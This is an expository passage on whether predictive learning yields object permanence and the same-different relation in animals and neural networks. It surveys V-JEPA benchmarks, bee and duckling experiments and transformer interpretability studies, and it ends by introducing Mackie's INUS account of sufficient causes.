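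A predictive learner would have learned to expect the jumps, so this is good evidence that chicks don't get object permanence from visual prediction. It is weaker evidence about people, who are far less mature at birth. Experience still matters for chicks. In other experiments by Wood, chicks raised with objects that changed abruptly instead of smoothly were worse at recognising them.

### Predicting in a learned representation

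V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, starts without any such expectation. In training, a program hides large blocks of each video. An encoder f turns the visible part V into a representation, and a predictor p uses this to guess the representation of the hidden part H. A second encoder, f̄, processes the whole video and supplies the correct answer for H. Training reduces

error = ‖p(f(V)) − f̄(H)‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the guess and the answer.

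The model never has to draw the hidden pixels. If a ball rolls past a tree, no one could predict how every leaf will flutter, so an encoder that drops the leaves and keeps the ball makes the answer easier to predict. The danger is that the easiest representation to predict is one that is the same for every video. The designers guard against this by not training f̄ directly. Its weights are a running average of the first encoder's weights,

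θ̄ ← αθ̄ + (1 − α)θ

so the answers change only slowly. The designers built in this objective, but they wrote no rule about objects and gave the network no slots for them.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave V-JEPA a version of the infant test. They had the trained model predict the representation of upcoming frames and measured its error when the frames arrived. They then compared pairs of videos that differed in one impossible event, and counted the model as right if its error was higher for the impossible video. It was right 98% of the time on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel; guessing would give 50% on each. Untrained networks with the same architecture were near chance, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the result.

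Garrido and colleagues compared a smaller version of the model with untrained networks, property by property. On object permanence, it scored 85.7% on IntPhys, 70.7% on GRASP and 72.1% on InfLevel, against 51% to 54% for untrained networks. It also did well on continuity of motion and constancy of shape, but showed no significant gain over untrained networks on solidity, collision or constancy of colour. Solidity matters for the two identical balls because, if they were on the same track, a learner can infer that they collided only if it treats balls as unable to pass through each other.

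The model didn't need much data. When trained repeatedly on the same 128 hours of instructional video, it still scored over 70% on every property the team tested in that comparison. The kind of video mattered more than the amount, and a model trained only on short clips of simple actions, such as throwing something, scored close to chance. The prediction target also mattered, as VideoMAEv2, which fills in missing pixels, did only marginally better than an untrained network.

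Garrido and colleagues conclude that a learner doesn't need hardwired core knowledge to understand intuitive physics. Their results show that training on prediction can produce a sensitivity to impossible events that nobody programmed in. But the reported scores are somewhat inflated, because the team chose the length of past video that worked best for each model and property. A bigger problem is that a model's error can be higher for the impossible video in a pair for reasons other than an expectation about the hidden object.

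### A harder version of the test

Several members of the same team then built a more difficult benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which groups its videos in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls along a path with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or goes straight on. Changing course is possible only with the brick, and going straight on only without it, so a model can't succeed just by treating one movement as odd. The scenes are realistic, objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests, and in some videos objects go out of view because the camera moves.

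| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| People | | 96.4% |

The best chatbot in the comparison scored 55.6%, while people scored at least 92% even on a separate set of the hardest scenes. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but V-JEPA's drop from nearly perfect to nearly chance is striking because the tests are supposed to measure the same ability.

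Limited memory may be part of the reason. V-JEPA processes about three or four seconds of video at a time, and the videos in IntPhys 2 last around ten. If a ball disappeared before the model's window began, the model can't use it in its prediction, whatever it has learned about hidden objects. A model could therefore score near 50% either because it lacks the expectation being tested or because it lost the information it needed to apply it.

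The training videos might also be a problem, since infants don't learn from instructional videos. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. A model trained on 128 hours of instructional video scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video, scored 52%.

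Su and colleagues suggest that learners may need to act as well as watch, because a child can compare what it does with what it then sees. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. The experiment also provides little evidence about the children's videos, because all the models scored so close to chance that the test could hardly have shown one kind of video to be better than another. The recordings also cover only about two hours a week of what a child sees.

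Information about what is physically possible does form inside networks with quite different training. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied video generators that learn to turn noise into video step by step. They ran this process backwards on real test videos to recover the network's internal states, then trained linear probes on those states to tell possible videos from impossible ones. On IntPhys and InfLevel, the probes averaged 81% for the best generator and 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video that the generators take as input performed at chance, so the information must arise inside the generator.

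On IntPhys 2, the same kind of probe scored between roughly 55% and 68% for every model tested. These scores show only that the information can be decoded from the network, not that the network predicts what will happen. When Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time, the layers that mattered most for making plausible videos were generally not the ones where the probes worked best.

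### What V-JEPA 2 keeps of a hidden ball

A benchmark gives a single score for a whole video. Xie and Alanwar instead examined V-JEPA 2's prediction at each moment after a ball disappears. They made pairs of films that are identical except in a band along the ball's path. In one film the ball carries on through the band, and in the other it vanishes. They hid the band from the model, had the predictor fill it in, and compared the result, ẑ, with the encoder's representation of the band in each film:

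e = (‖ẑ − z_gone‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_there‖₁) / ‖z_there − z_gone‖₁

If e is positive, the prediction is closer to the film in which the ball is still there. The table gives the percentage of 60 scenes where e was positive. The control scenes never had a ball, so an unbiased model would score zero on them. The "retrained" rows are for a predictor trained for 20,000 more steps on ordinary video, with masks that often hid part of the picture from some moment until the end of the clip.

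| Seconds since the ball was last visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 1.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Moving ball, control | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% | 35% |
| Stationary ball, control | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving ball, retrained | 100% | 95% | 95% | 57% | 42% |
| Stationary ball, retrained | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

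A moving ball disappears from the released model's prediction within 0.3 seconds. A stationary ball remains longer, but from half a second on, the prediction favours it in only 41% of scenes on average. Copying the last visible view would have scored about 97%.

As in the test with the closed box, the encoder's representation contains the information, but the predictor largely fails to use it, at least in these artificial scenes. The predictor does retain some information about the ball. On a scale from 0 for the film without the ball to 1 for the film with it, the prediction for a moving ball scores 0.43 after half a second, compared with 0.14 when there was never a ball. This could count as weak permanence or as none, depending on the threshold one chooses. Xie and Alanwar emphasise the yes-or-no result because that is what anyone using the predictor's output would get.

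Xie and Alanwar let the ball reappear in the last four frames to see where the predictor gets its information. A learner that treated it as one continuing ball should then become more confident about the whole gap. The prediction changed only for the moment just before the ball reappeared, from 0% to 15%. The predictor seems to fill the gap from whatever is next to it. In its original training, about 90% of each video was hidden, which left less nearby material to copy. When they hid that much of the scene, the middle-sized of the three V-JEPA 2 models kept a moving ball for 1.1 seconds, though the smallest and the largest still lost it almost at once. So the model's treatment of a hidden ball depends partly on how much of the rest of the scene is visible.

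### Training the expectation in

The missing expectation was easy to add. Xie and Alanwar trained only the predictor for another 3,000 steps, on artificial films in which a ball enters a box that later opens. Before this training, it predicted that the ball would be in the opened box in at most 17% of scenes. Afterwards it did so in every scene, even when the box had been closed for nearly three seconds and had moved. The perfect score is less impressive because the test scenes came from the same renderer as the training films, but the predictor still scored 85% to 97% with backgrounds from real video.

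The retrained predictor's expectation was quite rigid. When the last frames of a film showed that there was no ball in the band, it still mostly filled in a ball for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap. The expectation was also only as general as the training. The predictor in the last two rows of the table learned that hidden things stay put. After 0.8 seconds, its prediction for a moving ball was usually closest to a film in which the ball had stopped where it was last seen. Training with a different pattern of masks had nearly the opposite effect, with the predictor maintaining a moving ball for more than a second but not a stationary one. We would expect a child to have a single concept of permanence that covers both cases, but in these predictors they look more like separate habits.

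An experiment with real hands shows how such a habit can look like knowledge of one particular object. Xie and Alanwar edited a coin onto an open palm and checked whether the model predicted the coin after the hand had closed and opened again. A retrained predictor did so in 75% of cases when the coin had stayed in the hand, but also in every case where it had disappeared before the hand closed. The predictor had apparently learned that a hand which has held a coin will show a coin. The encoder partly caused this error, since it mostly lost track of the coin once a real hand closed. When Xie and Alanwar also trained the encoder, with examples of the coin being taken away, the model distinguished the cases, though on only a few events.

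### Surprise without permanence

The retraining on boxes also raised the model's score on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%, but some of that improvement must have come from getting used to computer-generated films, so it does not by itself show that the model had acquired object permanence. Xie and Alanwar also retrained the predictor on other artificial films. Without the special training on box interiors, the score was 94.3%, and with films in which nothing moved it was 93.8%. The score still rose to 88.7% with films in which every object jumped to a random position in every frame, so that nothing could be learned about objects persisting. The ranking of these versions changed when surprise was computed differently.

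Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found a more basic problem with using prediction error as a measure of surprise. They rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stopping at the height of the platform or continuing to fall. Stopping is possible only with the platform, and continuing to fall is possible only with the opening. If V-JEPA 2's prediction error measured physical impossibility, it should have been higher for falling with the platform and for stopping with the opening. On average it was higher for stopping in both cases, so the error followed the ball's trajectory and not whether that trajectory was possible.

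Testing the model only over the opening would have made it look as if it understood support. Hristov and colleagues chose an error threshold on separate films and classified any film with a higher error as impossible. Averaged over possible and impossible films, the accuracy of this rule was 81% over the opening but 27% on the platform. It wrongly classified about 69% of the possible films as impossible, including every one in which the ball came to rest on the platform.

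They also found, in other videos, that the error was often higher for a single frozen frame than for the original moving clip, and that changing the colours throughout a clip could lower it. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that its model's prediction error rises when an object suddenly jumps to another place. When Hristov and colleagues tested that model, changing an object's colour also raised the error, and the stronger colour changes raised it more than giving the model the wrong action did. A sudden colour change arguably violates an expectation too, since objects don't usually change colour suddenly. But the size of the error doesn't show which expectation was broken, so a higher error after a jump doesn't establish that the model expects continuous motion.

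Networks trained only on still images can score well on IntPhys 2. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) recorded how four such networks represented each frame of a video and measured how smoothly each network's representation changed from frame to frame. In each pair of videos, they labelled the less smooth one as impossible. Each network alone was right 59% to 62% of the time. When they used the network with the clearest answer for each pair, accuracy rose to 93.3%, close to the human score.

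That jump is surprisingly large. A majority vote would be right about 65% of the time if the four networks made their mistakes independently, but it was right 77.5% of the time. Their mistakes must offset each other unusually well, so the result needs repeating on other videos. Even if it holds up, Internò and colleagues say they have found a correlate of plausibility, not a representation of physics. Their measure gives a film the same score when it is played backwards.

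They also compared one of the networks with brain recordings from adults who watched one object go behind a screen and two come out. One brain signal, which grows with the number of objects a person is tracking, rose after the second object appeared, and so did the network's measure. But while the screen hid the object, the human signal stayed high and the network's measure fell to almost nothing. The network gets one frame at a time and has no way to retain a hidden object, yet it can still produce something like surprise when the extra object appears.

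### Newer models

In several tests from 2026, models generate what happens out of view instead of judging finished films. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) examined 9,600 videos from 23 models. In a typical case, the camera turns away from an event and then returns. The models tended to resume the event from the moment the camera turned away, as though time had passed only for what was on camera. In the model family where the study compared sizes, increasing the number of weights from 1.3 billion to 14 billion lowered the score for the returning object's state from 0.66 to 0.62.

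Designers have responded by building more into their models. Some models keep a memory of earlier views, or a three-dimensional map of the scene. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) notes that both are strongly biased towards scenes where nothing changes, so they would help with a parked car but not with a rolling ball. *World Observer* (2026) describes newer systems that explicitly compute how hidden objects move, using simulation or motion planning. Its own model generates a second, panoramic video, so an object that leaves the main view is still in the panorama. But a ball behind a screen is hidden in the panorama too.

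The alternative is to keep the architecture unchanged and supply more of the concept through the data, as Zhang and colleagues did with their 1.5 million scripted clips. In one of their tasks, two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and open again, and the model has to show each object in the box it went into. A model can't get this right by putting the objects back where they were. In blind comparisons of 14 models, the trained model came third. The two models ahead of it were commercial systems that work differently, and based on the ratings, people would be expected to prefer their videos to the trained model's only about 56% of the time. But the comparisons don't show how often any of the models gets the swap right.

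Judging such videos is itself difficult. *World Observer* points out that several recent tests use another AI model to rate whether an object's reappearance looks natural, which can't verify where the object went. With the two identical balls, a video would look natural whether they passed each other or bounced back. To tell whether a model had kept track of which ball was which, the test would need something like the crack, which shows up again only if the correct ball breaks.

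## Same and different as abstract relations

A learner could keep track of every ball on a table without having any general notion of two things being alike. Suppose it predicts that red balls will bounce and blue ones won't. Its response f is then the same for any two red balls a and b, so f(a) = f(b). But the learner hasn't compared the balls, and only an observer who looks at both responses can tell that they match.

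The same-different relation is whether two items are alike or unlike, whatever they look like. To represent likeness, a learner needs a state R(a, b) that depends on both items at once and has the same value for two red balls as for two blue cubes or two equal notes. The ugly duckling theorem shows that how alike two things are depends on how one weights their features. Most experiments avoid this problem by using exact copies, so "same" here means qualitative identity, not numerical identity.

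### Matching items and matching relations

In a matching-to-sample task, an experimenter shows the learner a sample, such as a blue disc, and then offers a blue disc and a yellow one. Choosing the blue disc earns a reward. A learner could succeed with two unrelated habits, "after blue, choose blue" and "after yellow, choose yellow", so the important test uses items the learner has never seen.

In relational matching, the sample is a pair. If it consists of two spheres, the learner should choose two pyramids over a cube and a cylinder. If it consists of a sphere and a cone, the learner should choose the cube and the cylinder. None of the objects on offer looks like the sample, so the learner has to work out the relation within each pair and then compare the relations:

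match = S(S(a, b), S(c, d))

where S is 1 if its two inputs are the same and 0 if they differ. The inner S compares objects, and the outer one compares two answers. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, note that many species can tell whether two objects are the same, but that animals and children under six struggle with relational matching.

### Bees and ducklings

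In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues gave honeybees a matching-to-sample task. Each bee flew past a sample at the entrance of a Y-shaped maze and then chose between two arms, one of which matched the sample and held sugar water. One group trained for 60 trials with blue and yellow discs, and another with vertical and horizontal gratings. The experimenters then swapped the materials, and both groups still chose the arm that matched the sample. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reports that transfer also worked between smells and colours, and that bees could learn the opposite task, where the item that did not match was always rewarded.

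Sceptics have suggested that the bees were only showing flower constancy, the habit of returning to the same kind of flower while it pays. Giurfa replies that this habit depends on reward, and the sample at the entrance never provided any. Flower constancy also can't explain how bees learned to choose the item that differed. Both replies seem good, but the bees were experienced foragers, and nobody knows what they had learned before the experiment. Their first choices in training were random, though, so they didn't arrive with a preference for matching.

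Learning to match does not always transfer to new items. In *Learned Use of Picture Cues by Bumblebees*, ten bumblebees learned to use a picture as a cue to the matching object. Eight of them had one trial each with new items, and only two chose the match. The test was very small, but this result is what one would expect if the bees had learned a separate habit for each picture.

In 2016, Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik tested newly hatched ducklings using imprinting, the process by which a duckling learns to follow its mother. The ducklings first saw a pair of moving objects that were either the same or different in shape or colour. Each then chose between following a new matching pair and a new mismatched pair. Lifelines Blog's *Study suggests ducklings understand same vs different* (2016) reports that 32 of 47 ducklings followed the pair with the familiar relation when the objects varied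 in shape, and 45 of 66 did when they varied in colour. Both are 68%, a little below the "three-quarters" in the University of Oxford's *Bird-brained?* (2016). If the ducklings had chosen at random, 77 or more of the 113 would follow the familiar relation in roughly one in 10,000 such experiments.

The ducklings received no reward and had very little experience. Which relation they followed depended on what they had just seen, but it is hard to see how they could have learned to store a relation between two objects, as well as the objects themselves, in about a day of life. They probably inherited that tendency, which evolved in their ancestors. Kacelnik and Martinho suggest that it helps a duckling recognise its mother, whose outline changes whenever she swims, turns or spreads her wings.

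### Detecting variety

In 2008 the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that animals can pass many same-different tests without grasping a relation. Experimenters had often used displays of, say, 16 icons that were either all alike or all different, and an animal can sort such displays by how varied they are. One measure of variety is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the fraction of the icons that are of type i. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 and sixteen different ones have an entropy of 4 bits, but two different icons have only 1 bit. Pigeons trained on large displays do worse as the number of icons falls, as they should if they respond to variety. Relational matching with large displays could work in the same way, with the animal choosing the display that is about as varied as the sample.

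This objection applies to the ducklings too, since two different objects are more varied than two identical ones. But the entropy of a pair doesn't depend on what the objects look like, so an animal that responds to it has already abstracted away from particular shapes such as spheres and pyramids.

The objection is harder to apply to the bees, because they passed the sample before they saw the two choices and had to remember it, which they can do for about five seconds. They may have relied on familiarity. If a nerve cell responds more weakly to something it has just responded to, a weak response indicates a match, and a bee can learn to fly towards whatever produces the weaker response, or the stronger one. That would work for colours, gratings and smells. Giurfa describes a network, modelled on a part of the bee's brain involved in memory called the mushroom bodies, that reproduces the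 bees' performance on both tasks. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* therefore leaves open whether the bees need a concept of matching to succeed or only simpler associative processes.

A familiarity signal depends on whether two items match, whatever they are, so it meets the definition of R(a, b) given above. But a bee might be able to use the signal only to choose where to fly, and not to compare it with another such signal. Relational matching tasks test this ability to compare, and the animal evidence on them is more mixed. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, report that in some studies only great apes with extensive language experience or special training have succeeded, and that crows have succeeded after training on simpler matching tasks.

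Sameness also can't be only a matter of variety, because variety ignores arrangement. The patterns ABA and ABB each contain two items of one type and one of another, so both have an entropy of about 0.92 bits. To tell them apart, a learner has to register which items are the same.

### Marcus's argument

Gary Marcus and colleagues used these patterns with seven-month-old infants in 1999. The infants heard strings of made-up syllables such as "ga ti ga", then strings of new syllables, some with the same pattern, like "wo fe wo", and some with the other, like "wo fe fe". They looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar. Marcus concluded that they had learned a rule with a variable, namely that the third syllable is the same as the first, whatever the first is. He argued that the neural networks of the time could not learn such a rule, because they learned only associations between the particular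 items they had met.

Geiger and colleagues agree that those networks could not do it, and give a mathematical reason. The networks had one input unit per item, which was 1 when that item occurred and otherwise 0. In training, the change to a weight w on an input x is

Δw = −η δ x

where η is the size of the training step and δ measures how the error depends on the unit that the weight feeds into. If "wo" never occurs in training, its x is always 0, so its weights never change and are still random when the test begins.

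But this is a fact about how the items were encoded, and other encodings avoid the problem. If each item is instead a list of random numbers, every input unit is active in training, and the same weights can compare any two lists. Geiger and colleagues write out weights that compute

D = Σᵢ [ReLU(aᵢ − bᵢ) + ReLU(bᵢ − aᵢ)] = Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. D is zero only if the two lists are identical. Here a and b act as variables in much the sense Marcus had in mind, although no unit was set aside for "same".

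Ordinary training can also produce a solution. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on pairs labelled "same" or "different" and tested it on items that had not appeared in training. The network soon performed above chance, and it approached perfect accuracy after more than 1,000 examples.

Their second experiment matters more for a predictive learner, because it used no labels. They trained an LSTM to predict the next item in all 380 ABA sequences that can be made from 20 items. They then gave it a first item from a set of 26 it had never seen, and counted its continuation as correct if it produced a different item and then the first one again. The network learned to do this after tens of thousands of training examples, many of them repeats, which is far more than infants heard.

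Geiger and colleagues had to change the network's output for this to work, because a standard language model chooses from a fixed list of items and never learns to choose one that didn't occur in training. They had the network output a list of numbers, scored it by its squared distance from the correct item, and took the nearest item as its prediction. The training objective therefore rewards nearness, much as it did when Liu and colleagues replaced bins with coordinates in the orbit experiment. In the main results, each item was only two numbers, which define a point in a plane. Twenty points cover a small region of a plane fairly well, so the network may have learned to copy those points and then extended the copying to points in between. That would be a real generalisation, but a weaker one than learning a rule that applies to any item.

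### Comparing two comparisons

The same study tested relational matching under the name hierarchical equality. A network with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000 labelled examples, and one with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000. Geiger and colleagues then took a network trained only to compare single items and applied it three times, once to each pair and once to the two results. It did better than chance without any training on the hierarchical task, and was almost perfect within 2,000 examples.

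This is an answer to the psychologist David Premack, who had suggested that only language makes such comparisons possible. But it only partly answers what a network can acquire unaided, because the designers built the structure of the task into the architecture by wiring the three copies together in the right order. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this and leave training a network to combine the pieces itself to future work.

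It can also be unclear whether a network that gives the right final answers has made both of the inner comparisons. In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues describe a system that computes whether the first pair matches, and computes the final answer directly from all four items. No part of it compares the second pair, but its two results together determine whether that pair matches. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is yes, the second pair must match too. By redefining the variables, we can therefore describe the same system as one that compares each pair separately. Whether a network "contains" a judgement of sameness thus depends partly on which quantities inside it we treat as its parts.

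### Networks that see pictures

Geiger and colleagues' networks received each item as a ready-made list of numbers. A network that receives a picture must first find the objects in it, and early results with pictures were poor. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) studied convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture and were then the standard design for vision. It mentions follow-up work by Kim, Ricci and Serre in which these networks failed to transfer the relation to new objects even after hundreds of thousands of examples, and contrasts the networks with the ducklings.

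Later convolutional networks overcame that failure. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) cites some that learned to classify pairs of abstract shapes. In 2022, however, Puebla and Bowers found that accuracy dropped sharply when the test shapes were of a different kind from the training shapes.

Pretraining changed the results. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) started with a CLIP vision transformer already trained on 400 million captioned pictures. They trained it further on 6,400 pictures, each showing two objects and labelled "same" or "different", and then tested it on new objects of four kinds. The table gives the percentage correct, where guessing would score 50.

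| Further training on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs of objects | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The network trained on squiggles averaged 97.8% on the three kinds of object it had not trained on. Each score is the median of five runs, and one of the squiggle runs did much worse. The squiggle network also got most of a set of realistic three-dimensional scenes right, where comparing pixels would fail because the two copies of an object could face different ways.

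Squiggles probably worked best because they have no colour or texture, so the network had to compare shapes. After training on coloured shapes, the network called two objects "same" 89% of the time when they shared colour and texture but not shape. A transformer with no pretraining called objects "same" 86% of the time even when they shared only their colour. It still scored about 91% on ordinary test pictures of this kind, where objects that differed always differed in colour too. It had learned something close to "has the same colour as", which a test can't distinguish from sameness unless it includes different objects that share a colour.

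### How a transformer compares two objects

Lepori and colleagues looked inside such networks to see how they reach an answer. Each picture showed either one pair of objects to classify as same or different, or two pairs for relational matching. The objects came in 16 shapes and 16 colours. After further training, CLIP and DINOv2 transformers scored at least 97% on both tasks.

These networks seem to work in two stages. In the first few layers, the patches of each object exchange information mainly with one another, and the networks encode shape and colour separately. Lepori and colleagues could replace the colour in an object's representation without affecting its shape, and the network's answer changed accordingly. Around the middle layers, the patches of one object begin to take in information from those of the other. In the relational task, attention between the two pairs peaks after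 attention within each pair, which is the order a person might use.

Halfway through the CLIP network, one direction in the representation stands for "same" and another for "different". When Lepori and colleagues added the "different" direction to the representation of two identical objects, the network treated them as different. Adding the "same" direction instead had almost no effect. This is evidence that the network uses the concept, which is the third grade of having one. In later layers, a probe could still read the judgement but the intervention no longer worked, which suggests that the network had stopped using the information by then.

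Lepori and colleagues also tested how general the comparison is by replacing the network's internal representations of colour or shape with invented ones. The network still compared these correctly when they were sums of familiar representations, but did less well when they were averages and failed when they were random numbers. So the comparison it had learned extends beyond particular memorised objects, but not to every possible pair of things. Requiring it to work for every pair may be too strict, since a random pattern of activity may not correspond to any colour, and it is not obvious that a human brain would pass an equivalent test.

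Without pretraining, the same architecture scored 76.5% when classifying a single pair and 50.1%, or chance, on relational matching. Lepori and colleagues then added two terms to the training objective. One rewarded the network for storing shape and colour separately, and the other rewarded it for attending first within objects, then within pairs and then between pairs, so the designers had built most of the procedure into the objective. With both terms, the network scored 94.1% on relational matching, but only 77.4% on new combinations of shape and colour.

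### Training for transfer

A change of training method can also rescue small convolutional networks, the kind that failed in 2018. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, trained networks with two, four or six convolutional layers on ten kinds of shape. With standard training, average accuracy was almost exactly 50%. They then used the same pictures for meta-learning, which divides the data into small episodes. In each episode the network practises on four to ten labelled pictures and then answers questions about three others of the same kind. If θ is the network's starting weights, practice changes them to

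θ′ = θ − α ∇L_practice(θ)

where L_practice is the error on the practice pictures and α is the size of the step. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the error of θ′ on the *other* pictures. Remembering the practice pictures doesn't help with this, but a way of comparing two shapes does.

The six-layer network became almost perfect on all ten kinds of shape. When Gupta and colleagues left one kind out of training and tested on it, accuracy was around 95% or higher for seven of the ten, and lower but still above chance for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. The network may have had a slight advantage in this test, because it saw a few labelled examples of the new shapes in each episode before answering. Even so, the architecture and the pictures were the same as in the earlier failures, so those failures were not due to a limit on what such networks can represent.

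### Multimodal models in 2026

Leading multimodal models can be given these tasks without being trained specifically for them. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, showed models two sample pictures that shared a made-up name and asked which of two other pictures had the same name. Each sample might show a row of three shapes in the order small, large, small, which is Marcus's ABA pattern applied to size. One choice had the same pattern with new shapes, and the other reused objects from the samples but broke the pattern. Neither answer is strictly wrong, and the score is the percentage of choices that follow the relation.

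| Model | Size and colour patterns, direct answer | Same, reasoning step by step | Matching by number, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 99.8 | 82.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 93.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5 | 99.9 | |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2 | 83.4 | |

When they answered directly, the three strongest models always chose the relation on the size and colour patterns, but not on the number test. The two smaller models mostly chose the familiar objects, as young children do, but switched to the relation when they reasoned in words first. More capable models have come out since, so these scores are not the current limit.

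In the number test, the samples had only the number of objects in common. Honeybees can do something similar. In *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, bees that saw three blue dots then chose three yellow lemons. The comparison is limited because the bees had learned through many rewards to match by number, whereas the models had to guess this rule from two pictures.

Minegishi and colleagues also examined models whose weights are public. In the larger ones, early layers grouped the four pictures by the objects they contained and later layers grouped them by relation, which resembles the two stages that Lepori and colleagues found. In Gemma-4-26B, disabling three of the attention heads that supported the relational choice reduced direct answers to chance. It also hurt performance on visual puzzles with a hidden rule more than disabling three random heads did. But when the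 model reasoned step by step with the same three heads disabled, it chose the relation 100% of the time. The model can therefore also find the relation through language, which gives Premack's suggestion some support, since language can be enough when visual comparison fails even if it may not be necessary for comparing relations.

### What the task adds to prediction

Most of the successful networks in these experiments trained at some point on labelled examples of "same" and "different". The CLIP transformer already contained some of the relevant information before any further training, since a linear probe on it could tell same from different with 80% to 100% accuracy, depending on the kind of object. Training with labels taught the network which of the many facts about a pair mattered, and the choice of squiggles kept it from relying on colour.

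CLIP does not clearly show that a model can learn sameness without help, because people write captions such as "two of the same cup". DINOv2 learned without captions and did as well in Lepori and colleagues' tests, so captions are not essential to pretraining. But DINOv2's training objective also builds in a little sameness, because it rewards consistency across views of a picture. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining data matters more than the objective.

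Noticing sameness helps a learner predict what comes next only when sameness affects what comes next, as it does in the ABA sequences. A learner that has no idea which of 20 items comes third has log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of uncertainty, while one that knows the third item repeats the first has none. However, 20 separate habits, one for each item, remove the same uncertainty, so the habits and the general rule fit the training data equally well. Geiger and colleagues' network was nearly perfect on its training sequences long before it could handle new items, so its later success with new items did not come from the need to get more of the training sequences right.

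Meta-learning closes this gap by scoring the network on pictures it has not practised on. Predictive training would create a similar pressure if the data kept introducing new items, as ordinary text does. When a novel introduces a character with an invented surname, a language model can predict the name's next appearance only by copying it from earlier in the text, because the name did not occur in any previous data. This is a good reason to expect prediction on rich data to produce something like Marcus's rule. The multimodal models' success fits this expectation but doesn't confirm it, since their developers also train them in other ways.

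Copying an item requires less than judging that two items are the same. A network can carry a surname forward without forming a state for "these two match" that it could compare with another such state. Learning to predict would favour forming such states only if the relation between one pair helped predict the relation between another. For example, a film might show two balls of the same colour whenever the next two boxes hold matching toys, but few films are like that. Text comes closer to meeting this condition, because people write that two things are the same and then say what follows from it.

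## What makes a cause sufficient, and why observation may not reveal it

A learner that can follow objects and compare them may still not know what makes them move. Suppose a red ball sometimes rolls behind a screen, and whenever it does, a blue ball rolls out on the other side a moment later. When the red ball stays put, so does the blue one. The red ball may be hitting the blue one, or a machine under the table may be launching both, with a short delay between them. The two cases could look identical on film, but only in the first is the red ball enough to set the blue one moving.

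Three ideas with similar names are easy to confuse. A sufficient cause is enough to bring about its effect. The principle of sufficient reason is the doctrine that everything has a cause or explanation. "Causal sufficiency", in research on learning causes from data, is the assumption that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. A better name is the no-hidden-common-cause assumption.

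### Mackie's house fire

In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) imagined experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. They can't mean that the short circuit was necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. Nor can they mean that it was sufficient by itself, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a working sprinkler in the right spot. The short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a working sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other two conditions would not have started a fire without the short circuit.

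Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and Y,

P occurs exactly when (A and X) or Y

while neither A nor X is enough alone. Here A is the short circuit, X is the flammable material and the missing sprinkler, and Y covers every other way for the fire to start. Anyone who says that the short circuit caused this particular fire usually implies, in addition, that A and X were present and that nothing in Y was.

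A strong push fits the same pattern. It gets a ball past the screen only if the surface is smooth and the path is clear, and tilting the table could also get the ball across. What belongs in X depends on what one takes for granted. Mackie's example is influenza. If we ask what causes it in people in general, the virus is part of the answer. If we ask about people already exposed to the virus, the answer is whatever makes some of them fall ill and not others. Similarly, on a table that is always smooth and clear, a strong push is a sufficient cause by itself.

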